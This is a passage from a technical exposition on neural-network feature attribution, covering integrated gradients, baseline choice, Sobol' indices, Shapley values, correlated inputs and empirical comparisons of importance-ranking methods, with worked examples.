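Adding up this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change in the output, f(x) − f(c). The part that comes from input i is its integrated gradient:

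IG_i = (x_i − c_i) · (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line)

The integrated gradients of all the inputs therefore add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

In the example network, take x1 = 1, x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 0.2, with a baseline of 0 for every input. The sum of x1 and x2 passes 1 when t is 5/9, so the derivative with respect to each is 0 over the first five ninths of the line and 2 over the rest, an average of 0.889. The integrated gradients are 0.889 for x1, 0.8 × 0.889 = 0.711 for x2 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for x3. They add up to 1.7, the network's output. Multiplying each input by its derivative at the end point would give 2, 1.6 and 0.1, which add up to 3.7.

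Software approximates the average by computing the derivatives at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, and they advise checking the total and adding points if it is off. For the function above, their formula with 20 points gives 0.874 instead of 0.993, an error of 12 per cent, because it places each point at the end of its step and misses the steepest part of the curve. With 50 points, the number *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses for tables of data, it gives 0.944. Moving each of the 20 points to the middle of its step gives 0.991 without computing any more derivatives.

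Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, so the method takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a single derivative. This is still a small amount for one case.

### The price is a baseline

The result depends on the baseline as well as on the network and the case. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example in which the output is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of 0 for both, each input gets half the credit. If the baseline is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the second gets all the credit. An input equal to its baseline always gets zero, so if a lender uses the average applicant as the baseline, income gets no credit for anyone with an average income.

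The effect also appears when inputs are ranked over a whole dataset. The table gives each input's share of the absolute integrated gradients, summed over the same four cases, for two baselines.

| Baseline for every input | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% | 35.8% | 22.0% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 52.0% | 17.1% |

x1 ranks first with one baseline and x2 with the other. In the third case, where x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.3 and x3 = 1, the change is even greater. Measured from 0, x3 accounts for the entire output of 0.5. Measured from 1, x3 has not changed and gets nothing, while x1 and x2 get −1.07 and −0.93 for lowering the output from 2.5 to 0.5.

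Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is near zero and the input contains no signal, such as a black picture for an image network. A table of loan applications has no obvious equivalent, since an applicant with zero income, zero age and zero debts is not neutral. The choice is disputed even for images, because black pixels can be part of what a picture shows. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) relates the problem to how a missing input is defined, since each baseline corresponds to a different definition.

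The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test of integrated gradients on 500 photographs, using a score for which higher is better. Changing only the baseline, from a black image to a blurred copy of the photograph, nearly doubled the score from 0.156 to 0.304. Using the average colour as the baseline gave 0.272.

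One response, called expected gradients, is to average the integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. According to *FRInGe* (2026), this makes the results more stable and less dependent on any one baseline. The analyst must still decide which data to draw from. Comparing a refused applicant with all past applicants answers a different question from comparing them only with those the lender approved.

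The straight line is also a choice, and other paths can divide the credit differently. In the case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.8, if x1 rose from 0 to its full value before x2 started to rise, the first hidden unit would switch on only while x2 was rising, and x2 would get all of the 1.6 that this unit adds to the output. Raising x2 first would give all of it to x1. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, which is a good reason to prefer it. They also point out that averaging over several paths can treat such inputs alike and still divide the credit differently from the straight line.

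## What holding the other inputs fixed leaves out

Sweeps and output derivatives isolate one input by holding the others fixed. The result is easy to explain, because any change in the output must come from the input that changed. But both methods miss effects that appear only when several inputs change together. And if some inputs normally rise and fall together, changing one alone creates combinations of values that never occur in practice.

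### Corners that a sweep never reaches

In the example network, y = 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·max(0, x3), the output is 0.25 when all three inputs are 0.5. From there, raising x1 to 1 adds 1 to the output, and lowering x2 to 0 changes nothing. Making both changes leaves the output at 0.25, not the 1.25 predicted by adding the separate effects, because x1 and x2 still sum to 1. Sweeps from the centre cannot reveal this because they include no point where both inputs differ from 0.5.

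Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave a geometric argument for how much such sweeps miss. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, the possible combinations fill a square for two inputs, a cube for three and a hypercube for more. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time by up to 0.5 never leaves the sphere that just touches the faces of the cube. For an even number of inputs n, the sphere's share of the volume is

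(π/4)^(n/2) / (n/2)!

where the exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers up to n/2. The share is 79 per cent for two inputs and about half for three, but only 0.0025, or a quarter of one per cent, for ten. Even this is generous, because the sweeps cover only a cross of straight lines inside the sphere.

The volume figure alone does not show that a ranking is wrong, because any finite set of points has zero volume, including a random sample spread over the whole cube. If the output is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, sweeps from a single reference point recover every curve, however many inputs there are. But an analyst who has only the sweeps cannot tell whether the output has this form, and the output of a network with hidden units usually does not.

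Many published analyses run this risk. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields, published between 2012 and 2017. Their headline figure is that 42 per cent failed to explore the space of inputs properly. They found that 34 per cent of the papers changed one factor at a time, 41 per cent moved factors together, and the rest were unclear or had no sensitivity analysis. Only 7 per cent of the models were clearly linear. Depending on how the unclear cases are counted, they conclude that the share with inadequate methods could be anywhere from just over 20 per cent, if every model that might be linear is linear, to 65 per cent.

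The review covers models of all kinds, so it does not measure practice with neural networks specifically. It suggests that analysts vary one input at a time partly because a simulation is more likely to crash when many factors change at once. A trained network does not have this problem, because it returns a number for any combination of inputs, but the analyst also gets no warning when a combination makes no sense.

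### Repeating the changes from many starting points

The simplest repair keeps the one-at-a-time changes but makes them from many places. Max Morris published a method of this kind in 1991, now known as the elementary effects method:

1. Pick a random starting point and run the network there.
2. Move one input by a fixed step and divide the change in the output by the step. The result is that input's elementary effect.
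3. Without moving the first input back, move another, and continue until every input has moved once.
4. Repeat from new random starting points, taking the inputs in a new random order each time.

Suppose the step is 0.5 and the example network starts at x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.4 and x3 = 0.1, where the output is 0.05. Moving x1 to 0.7 raises the output to 0.25, an effect of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Then moving x2 to 0.9 raises it to 1.25, an effect of 2, and moving x3 to 0.6 raises it to 1.5, an effect of 0.5. If x2 had moved before x1, its effect would have been 0.4 and x1's would have been 2, because moving either one first increases the effect of moving the other.

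The analyst then takes the mean and standard deviation of each input's effects. The original method averaged the signed effects, and a later version averages their absolute values so that positive and negative effects cannot cancel. With starting values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the effects of x1 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, while those of x3 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of zero. As with the output derivatives, a large standard deviation may come from an interaction or from a nonlinear effect of the input itself.

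Each path takes one more run than the network has inputs, so ten paths through a network with 1,000 inputs take 10,010 runs. Analysts often use only 4 to 10 paths, which makes the estimates rough. With ten paths in the example network, the mean for x1 would typically be off by about 0.26, half the gap between x1 and x3. That is accurate enough to screen out inputs that have no effect, but not to rank inputs whose effects are close in size.

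### Dividing up the variance

Another remedy is to vary all the inputs at once and measure how much of the resulting output variance each one accounts for. These shares are called Sobol' indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. Their standard form assumes that the inputs vary independently.

An input's first-order index is the share of the output's variance that it explains by itself. Saltelli and colleagues describe it as the expected fraction by which the variance would fall if one could fix that input. For independent inputs, the index is the variance of the input's partial dependence curve divided by the variance of the output:

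S_i = Var(average output given x_i) / Var(output)

In the example network with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve for x1 is x1² + 0.25. Its variance is 4/45, or about 0.089, and the variance of the output is 35/144, or about 0.243. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of 36.6 per cent for x1 and, by symmetry, for x2. The curve for x3 is a straight line with a variance of 1/48, which gives an index of 8.6 per cent.

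These three indices add up to 81.7 per cent. The other 18.3 per cent comes from interactions, and since x3 only adds to the output, all of it belongs to x1 and x2 together. An input's total index is its own share plus every interaction it takes part in:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 36.6% | 36.6% | 8.6% |
| Total index | 54.9% | 54.9% | 8.6% |

The total indices add up to more than 100 per cent because the interaction is counted for both x1 and x2. On either index, x1 is well ahead of x3, but varying x1 with the other inputs held at zero shows no effect.

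First-order indices alone can miss an important input. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a function that multiplies two independent inputs. If both inputs have a mean of zero, each has a flat partial dependence curve, so both first-order indices are zero. All the variance comes from the interaction, so both total indices are 100 per cent.

Analysts seldom have a formula to work from, so they estimate the indices by running the network on random cases:

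1. Draw a list A of N random cases and a separate list B of the same length.
2. For each input, copy list A but take that one input's values from B.
3. Run the network on A, B and all the copies. With n inputs this takes N(n + 2) runs.
4. For an input's total index, take the change in output between each case in A and its copy. Halve the average squared change and divide by the output's variance.
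5. For its first-order index, multiply each of those changes by the output for the matching case in B. Average the products and divide by the variance.

In step 5, a case in B and its matching copy share only one input, so the products average above zero only if that input affects the output on its own. Step 4 changes one input at a time from N random starting points. *Global Activity Scores* (Yue and Ökten, 2025) gives the formula behind this step, which shows that the mistake is using a single starting point, not changing one input at a time.

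Output derivatives can save some of this work. If the inputs are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, Sobol' and Kucherenko proved that

total index ≤ (mean squared derivative) / (π² × variance of the output)

In the example network, the derivative for x1 is 2 in half of all cases and 0 in the other half, so its mean square is 2 and the limit is 83 per cent. The limit for x3 is 10.4 per cent. The true total indices are 54.9 per cent for x1 and 8.6 per cent for x3. An analyst can use the limit to rule out inputs with little computation, because a small mean squared derivative guarantees a small total index. An input with a large mean squared derivative may still have a small total index if the function is steep only over a very short distance. Yue and Ökten also found derivative measures less reliable when the function is noisy, and replaced the derivatives with differences over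 longer distances.

Sobol' indices remove the arbitrary reference point of a sweep, but they depend on the distribution the analyst chooses for the inputs. If all three inputs in the example network stay between 0 and 0.5, x3 accounts for all the variance. If they stay between 0.5 and 1, x1 and x2 each account for 48.5 per cent and x3 for 3 per cent, with no interaction. *Interpretable machine learning of halo gas density profiles* (2025), which computes Sobol' indices for a model in cosmology, warns that sampling its inputs on a linear scale would have put too many cases at the high end of each input's range.

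### Sobol' indices for trained networks

In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) computed the indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The network had ten hidden units and classified 82.5 per cent of its test cases correctly. Glucose, body mass index and age came out as the most important inputs. Miao and Matveev tried sample sizes from 128 to 65,536 and found that the indices settled only with a large sample, even for this small network. If 65,536 is the number of cases in list A, computing the first-order and total indices took 655,360 runs.

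To check the ranking, they trained the same network again on only four inputs. It was right in about 80 per cent of test cases with glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, and in 69 per cent with the other four. This is fair evidence that the method picked a useful group, but it gives little information about the order within the group. They did not report results for the 68 other ways to choose four inputs from eight.

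They considered the method practically impossible for large image networks. The arithmetic bears them out if every pixel counts as an input. One of their image sets has pictures with 3,072 values each, so the same sample size would take about 200 million runs. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the number:

- *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates first-order indices from runs that already exist. Since the same runs serve for every input, their number need not grow with the number of inputs. The study covers two analog neural networks, one with about 10,000 input parameters and one with about 200,000. It leaves interactions to future work, although it expects them to be important in such networks.
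- *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) varies a few transformations of a picture instead of its pixels. It fits a polynomial to the network's responses and computes the indices from the polynomial's coefficients.
- *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) replaces a slow model with a statistical approximation, which requires a few to several hundred runs of the original. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) does much the same for a model of material strength, using 1,000 runs.

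An approximation that smooths over an interaction will give an index that is too low, so using an approximation is safe only if it predicts well on cases it was not fitted to.

The diabetes network also shows a limitation that more runs cannot fix. Two of its eight inputs were age and number of pregnancies. The standard sampling method draws every input independently, so some runs would pair the youngest patients with the largest numbers of pregnancies. The network's predictions for these patients would count towards the indices like any others.

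### Inputs that always move together

The problem is easiest to see when two inputs, x1 and x2, are equal in every case. Suppose both range from 0 to 1 and the correct output is their common value. Then the functions x1, (x1 + x2)/2 and 10·x1 − 9·x2 all give the correct output in every case. The table shows how each output changes when one or both inputs rise from 0 to 1.

| Function | Only x1 rises | Only x2 rises | Both rise |
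|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10·x1 − 9·x2 | 10 | −9 | 1 |

Judged by a sweep or a derivative, x2 is irrelevant in the first function, as important as x1 in the second, and nearly as important as x1 in the third. In the third, sweeping x1 with x2 held at 0.5 moves the output from −4.5 to 5.5, although the output stays between 0 and 1 in every actual case. The functions differ only for combinations of x1 and x2 that never occur. The input error terms have the same problem because each is a residual times an output derivative.

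For a network with no hidden layer, which of these functions training produces depends on the random starting weights. The derivative of the error with respect to a weight is the residual times the input's value. Since the two inputs have the same value in every case, both weights always change by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. Weights that start at 0.4 and 0 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping the starting values reverses the ranking. A penalty on the squared weights would gradually remove the difference and leave the two inputs tied.

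Exact copies are rare, but near-copies are common in real data. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the problems for standard explanation methods in engineering. In such data, a few unusual cases determine how the network treats each input separately. Raskutti and colleagues simulated pairs of near-copies in which the outcome depended on each pair's average. Methods based on the function, including integrated gradients, gave both members of a pair high scores. A method that removes an input and refits the model gave hardly any importance to either, because the other could take its place.

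Sobol' indices have the same problem. Suppose x2 always equals x1 and the network outputs x1. Fixing x2 then fixes the output, so the first-order index attributes 100 per cent of the output variance to x2, even though the network does not use it. If the analyst instead draws the two inputs independently, the index for x2 is zero, but nearly all the runs use input combinations that cannot occur.

The accumulated local effects method avoids the worst of these cases by averaging the derivatives at each value of an input only over observations that have about that value. This keeps the other inputs realistic, but the method still uses the derivative for one input alone. For 10·x1 − 9·x2, it gives x1 a slope of 10, as before.

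Moving the two inputs together and reporting one score for the pair is more reliable. All three functions then give the same score, as the last column of the table shows. The analyst can no longer tell which of the two inputs matters, but when they are exact copies, this can't be determined from the data anyway.

### An irrelevant input with a nonzero score

A study of forecasting from July 2026 turns the same construction into a test. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) considers a series in which each forecast uses the two previous values, an earlier one and a later one. In the data, the later value is always δ times the earlier. One model forecasts

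β × later

and another forecasts

β × later + γ × (later − δ × earlier)

The term in brackets is zero in every case that occurs, so the two models make the same forecasts. By the study's standard, the earlier value should therefore score zero in both.

All four gradient methods in the test, including the plain derivative and integrated gradients, gave the earlier value a score of zero in the first model and between 0.20 and 0.25 in the second. The second score is not zero because the derivative of the second formula with respect to the earlier value is −γδ, whether or not that value can ever change by itself in the data.

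The study also tested three methods that replace a removed value with one that fits the rest of the series. These correctly gave the earlier value zero in both models. But in another test, where the earlier value had a real effect of its own, two of the three still gave it zero and the third gave it only 0.01, while the gradient methods gave it 0.40 to 0.50. An analyst who switched to the replacement methods to avoid false positives would have missed this effect.

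Whether the gradient methods were wrong is also debatable, because the second model's formula contains the earlier value and changing it would change the forecast. The study's standard requires a zero score for any value that adds no information once the others are known. Here each value can be computed from the other, so under a strict reading of that standard both would score zero, even though the forecast depends on them.

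### The whole function or only the data

Researchers have argued about this choice mainly in connection with Shapley values, a method of attribution borrowed from game theory. To compute them, one reveals a case's inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. An input's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all possible orders. Calculating the expected output requires filling in the inputs that are still hidden, either with values drawn from all cases or with values drawn only from cases that match the revealed inputs.

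Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend drawing the unrevealed inputs from all cases, not just those that match the revealed inputs. In their example, x1 and x2 are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the function is just x1. When both are 1, the expected output before either is revealed is 0.5. With draws only from matching cases, revealing x2 first fixes x1 at 1 and raises the expected output to 1. Revealing x1 first also raises it to 1. Averaged over both orders, each input gets 0.25, although the function never uses x2. With draws from all cases, revealing x2 changes nothing, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets zero.

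Those who vary inputs one at a time argue that a program's inputs cause its output, and that you measure a cause by setting it by hand and leaving everything else alone. This argument is strongest when one input can change without the others. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors on the same machine, and the network computes 10·x1 − 9·x2. As long as both sensors work, the output is sensible. If the first reads 0.1 too high, the output is wrong by 1. An engineer needs to know about this before it happens, and an explanation based only on past data would not reveal it.

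However, a network's behaviour where there are no data depends largely on chance in training, as the random starting weights showed. Two networks that agree on every real case may get entirely different explanations. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland objected on these grounds to drawing from all cases in risk management, because it can give highly correlated inputs implausibly large scores. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that some of the combinations may be physically impossible. This objection is strongest when the analyst cares about the subject matter rather than one particular network.

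Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that each side is right for a different purpose, and tested both methods on two problems. The first was predicting whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster when they had computed the Shapley values by drawing the hidden inputs from all cases. The test favors this method because, in a linear model, its Shapley value is the input's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly the change the test measures.

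The second problem was to find genes that affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a linear model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Drawing from matching cases recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to genes that the model had left out. But they also found a similar benefit, without changing the method of explanation, when they used a different penalty on the weights that makes the model share weight among correlated genes.

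Spreading credit can also be useful when a characteristic has been left out of the model. In a model that predicted mortality from four measurements, Chen and colleagues gave credit to body mass index, which was not one of the four, because it is correlated with waist circumference and other measurements. If a lender has deliberately left out a sensitive characteristic, a score like this can reveal that the remaining inputs still carry information about it. The same score would mislead an applicant who asks what the lender's model uses.

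Drawing from matching cases is also much harder. It requires estimating how the inputs vary together, and even for a linear model, the computation needed for the exact method that Chen and colleagues describe grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the same choice arises in many other explanation methods. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which version they have computed. The same advice would help readers of sweeps and derivatives, because these always describe the function everywhere but reports usually don't say so.

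### From the network to the world

Neither side of this dispute claims to measure what would happen if someone changed the real quantity that an input represents. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers fed into the program, and say that their causal language applies only to the numbers. Saltelli and colleagues quote a warning that sensitivity analysis finds the sensitivity of a parameter "in the equation" and not in nature.

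Bigus's customer-satisfaction example shows why a better method of ranking cannot close the gap. Suppose the company's records show that satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, equals 10 minus 0.1 for every minute of waiting, and the network has learned this perfectly. There are at least two ways in which these records could have come about:

- Customers dislike waiting. A technician who cuts the average wait by ten minutes raises satisfaction by 1.
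- Customers dislike crowds, which the company does not record, and crowded days also have long waits. The technician cuts the wait by ten minutes, but the crowd is still there and satisfaction does not change.

The two situations produce identical records, so they also produce the same trained network and the same sweeps, derivatives, Sobol' indices and Shapley values. Distinguishing them requires information from outside the records. Raskutti and colleagues include a case like the second in their simulations, with hidden variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. Changing any of the inputs would not change the outcome, yet all of them count as relevant by every other definition.

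If the company starts to record crowding and trains the network on both crowding and waiting time, the analyst can average the predictions over the recorded levels of crowding to get the partial dependence on waiting time. Janzing and colleagues show that such an average equals the effect of actually setting an input, provided that the other inputs account for everything that influences both that input and the outcome.

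The other inputs also must not include any result of waiting. For example, if the records include whether the customer complained about the delay, holding complaints fixed removes part of the effect the company wants to measure. Waits must also vary among equally crowded days, or the network will have to extrapolate to combinations missing from its training data, as it did with the duplicate inputs.

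The company cannot verify from its records that it has listed every common cause, but it would not need to if it ran an experiment. If it brought in the extra technician on randomly chosen days, crowded and quiet days would be equally likely to get one. The difference in average satisfaction between days with and without the extra technician would then estimate the technician's effect without a network.

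## How the rankings fare when they are tested

Researchers have tested rankings in at least three ways. With simulated data, they know the rule that generated the outcome, so they can check whether the ranking matches it. With any network, they can change the inputs, record how the output changes, and check whether the ranking matches those changes. They can also retrain the network from new random starting weights and see whether the ranking stays the same.

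A method may meet one standard and fail another. If a network has come to rely on an irrelevant input, a ranking that puts this input first accurately describes the network but not the input's relevance in the data. A method that listed the inputs alphabetically would be stable, but its ranking would not show which inputs matter.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) divides the error in a simulation into the part caused by the fitted model's departure from the true function and the part caused by computing the scores from a limited number of cases. A good method can therefore perform poorly in a test because the network did not learn the function well. The simulations in *Null importance* avoid this problem by applying nearly all the methods to the true function instead of a fitted model.

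Even a known rule does not settle which ranking is correct. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the outcome is the product of two independent inputs, Z and W, plus noise. A third input, Q, is a noisy copy of Z. All three inputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the correlation between Q and Z is 0.8, their definitions give these values, where 1 is all the variance that the inputs can explain:

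| | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the best prediction | yes | yes | no |
| Predictive value alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value added to the other two | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

Q has a positive Shapley value because it helps when W is known and Z is not. A method that gives Q some credit is therefore right by the Shapley definition, though wrong by another.

### Three comparisons, three winners

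In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) compared seven methods of ranking inputs on a network that predicted the density of brown trout spawning nests from habitat characteristics.

| Method | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Derivatives of the output | Most useful, with the most complete results |
| Lek profile | Second, because it shows a curve for each input |
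| Perturbing each input | Sorted the inputs well, but unstable |
| Score computed from the weights | Sorted the inputs well, but unstable |
| Deleting an input from the trained network, or fixing it at its mean (two methods) | Identical results, with contributions not clear enough |
| Adding or removing inputs step by step | Poorest |

Nobody knew which habitat characteristics mattered most to the trout, so these verdicts are about how informative and stable the methods were, not whether the methods ranked the characteristics correctly.

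In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) made this objection and repeated the comparison on simulated data with a known ranking. A score called the connection weight approach had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly; the others found only the first few important inputs or none. Garson's algorithm, another weight-based score, did worst, although it was the one ecologists used most.

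Montaño and Palmer (2003), in *Numeric sensitivity analysis applied to feedforward neural networks*, proposed numeric sensitivity analysis as a measure that works for both quantitative and discrete inputs, which derivatives do not always do. Suppose a network's output depends on home ownership, recorded as 0 or 1, through the curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5))). Changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output from almost 0 to almost 1, but the derivative at either value is only about 0.0009. The curve is steep only between the two values, where there are no applicants. Montaño and Palmer concluded that their method was in general the best description of an input's effect, whatever the input's type.

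Three papers published within about a year favoured three different methods, but they do not strictly contradict one another because they used different data and compared different sets of methods. Two of the papers favoured a method that at least one of their authors had helped develop. Numeric sensitivity analysis was Montaño and Palmer's own, and *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* credits the connection weight approach to earlier work by Olden and Jackson.

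Simulated data became a more common check. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* (2007) used it to validate a method that randomises each input in turn and measures how much that input contributes to the network's predictive ability.

### Scores computed from the weights alone

Both the best and the worst method in the 2004 comparison use only the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, let w_ji be the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and v_j the weight from that unit to the output. The formula for Garson's score, which *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* gives in full, amounts to three steps:

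1. For each hidden unit, divide the absolute weight from each input by the sum of the absolute weights from all the inputs.
2. Multiply each result by |v_j| and add up the products for each input over the hidden units.
3. Divide each input's total by the sum of all the totals.

The connection weight score keeps the signs and skips the divisions:

C_i = w_1i·v_1 + … + w_mi·v_m

In the example network, y = 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.5·max(0, x3), Garson's method gives x1, x2 and x3 scores of 40, 40 and 20 per cent, and the connection weight method gives them 2, 2 and 0.5. Both sets of scores look sensible, but neither method uses the biases or the data. If the bias of the first hidden unit were −3 instead of −1, the unit would never switch on for inputs between 0 and 1, so x1 and x2 would have no effect, but both sets of scores would stay the same.

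The connection weight score is the formula for the output derivative with every activation slope set to 1. If the activation functions are straight lines with slope 1, the score is exactly the input's coefficient in the model. The score should also work well for sigmoid networks trained on nearly linear data, because the hidden units can stay on the steep, almost straight part of their curves, where their slopes are similar.

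When the relationship bends, the signs can cause trouble. Take a network with the output

y = max(0, x1) + max(0, −x1) + 0.1·max(0, x2)

where x1 ranges from −1 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 1. The first two terms add up to the size of x1, so x1 can move the output by 1 and x2 can move it by only 0.1. But the connection weight score for x1 is 1 − 1 = 0, which puts x2 first. Garson's score, which ignores the signs, gives x1 95 per cent.

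A different network reverses the result:

y = max(0, x1 + 1) − max(0, x1) + 0.1·max(0, x2)

If x1 is between 0 and 1, the first two terms always add up to 1, so x1 has no effect. The connection weight score is correctly 0, while Garson's is again 95 per cent. Keeping the signs of the weights makes the score more accurate when paths through the network cancel, but less accurate when different paths are active for different cases.

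The 2004 result is therefore good evidence for connection weights only on data like those Olden and colleagues simulated. If the relationships in those data were close to linear, the score had an advantage that it would lose on U-shaped ones. The same limit applies to *Variable importance in neural networks*, a later test on the statistics blog *R is my friend*. The blogger simulated 10,000 cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus noise, and changed Garson's algorithm to keep the signs of the weights. The scores matched the true coefficients well in a chart, but the blogger put off testing quadratic terms and interactions.

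Both scores are still used in fields far from trout ecology. *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* uses Garson's algorithm. *Estimating How Sounds Modulate Orientation Representation in the Primary Visual Cortex* uses connection weights to score neurons and repeats the 2004 conclusion that this method is the best.

### Known answers in 2025 and 2026

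*AGOP-IxG* compared five attribution methods on three simulated tasks, each with 5,000 cases and 20 inputs. Only five inputs mattered in the linear and sparse nonlinear tasks, and six in the interaction task. The networks had four hidden layers and sorted cases into three classes. The methods included LIME, which runs the network on random variations of a case and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, and SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values.

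The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the correct scores for single cases. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores rank the inputs in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
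| Input times derivative | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

LIME nearly ties for first place on the linear task but comes last on the other two. It fits a weighted sum, so it is well suited to a task whose rule is a weighted sum. For the same reason, a connection weight score that has been shown to work only on linear data calls for caution.

The low figures for the nonlinear tasks are harder to interpret. The correct scores for these tasks are the derivatives of the true rule multiplied by the inputs' distances from their averages. Multiplying each input by the network's derivative is almost the same formula, yet it reaches only 0.40 and 0.43. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from differences between the network and the rule. The networks had learned the noisy training labels perfectly but classified about 85 per cent of new cases correctly. Training also required only that the right class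 score highest, not that each class's score match the rule's.

Input times derivative gave 46 per cent of the total credit to inputs that were pure noise on the sparse task, and 54 per cent on the interaction task. The new method, AGOP-IxG, reduced these shares to 24 and 40 per cent. It first multiplies a case's derivatives by the table of averaged products that Koyamada and colleagues used, with its weakest directions removed. This favours inputs to which the network responds consistently across the training data.

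The method's advantage disappeared on real data. *AGOP-IxG* also reports a test on income and credit card records that replaced the top-ranked inputs with their averages, retrained the network and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The five methods differed by less than 3 per cent on this measure, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. Either the methods all found much the same important inputs, or the test was too coarse to separate them.

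Setting a network's weights by hand removes the doubt about what it has learned. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides such networks with matching data, and runs each test on both the handmade network and a trained one. If a method succeeds on the first and fails on the second, the failure is more likely due to the training than to the method.

Another approach compares two models that compute the same function. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) converts a network into an equivalent decision tree and applies the same importance methods to both. A method that uses only inputs and outputs should therefore give both the same scores. LIME, SHAP and three other methods gave the two models similar but not identical scores. The relative differences were larger for explanations of single cases than for overall rankings, but not negligible for either. Random sampling within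 the methods may explain part of these differences.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen kept the importance methods fixed and varied the models. They tested tabular foundation models, which are trained on many other datasets and use a new dataset's cases as context without changing their weights. When each definition of importance was paired with a method that matched it, these models usually recovered the true importance about as well as older kinds of model, and often better. The gains were clearest when importance meant an input's predictive value on its own. So the quality of a ranking depends on the model as well as the method.

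### Randomising what the network has learned

The correct attribution for a large network is usually unknown, but an attribution that reflects what the network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to design two tests for image networks. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attributions before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its attributions should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

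Plain derivatives changed in both tests and passed. So did GradCAM, which uses the derivatives at the last convolutional layer instead of at the input. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero during the backward pass, failed. Its attributions hardly changed even when all the weights were random. A combination of guided backpropagation and GradCAM failed too.

For integrated gradients and input times derivative, the rank correlation between the old and new signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both methods multiply the input by the derivative or an average of it. In a picture with a black background, most inputs are zero, so their attributions are also zero and the outline of the object remains visible whatever the network has learned.

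These tests detect methods that ignore the network, but not methods that also respond to something else, so passing them does not show that a method is right. The error shares from Bigus's procedure would change with the weights, because the weights enter every term. But the shares also change when someone corrects a mistyped target without changing the network, and the tests would not detect this.

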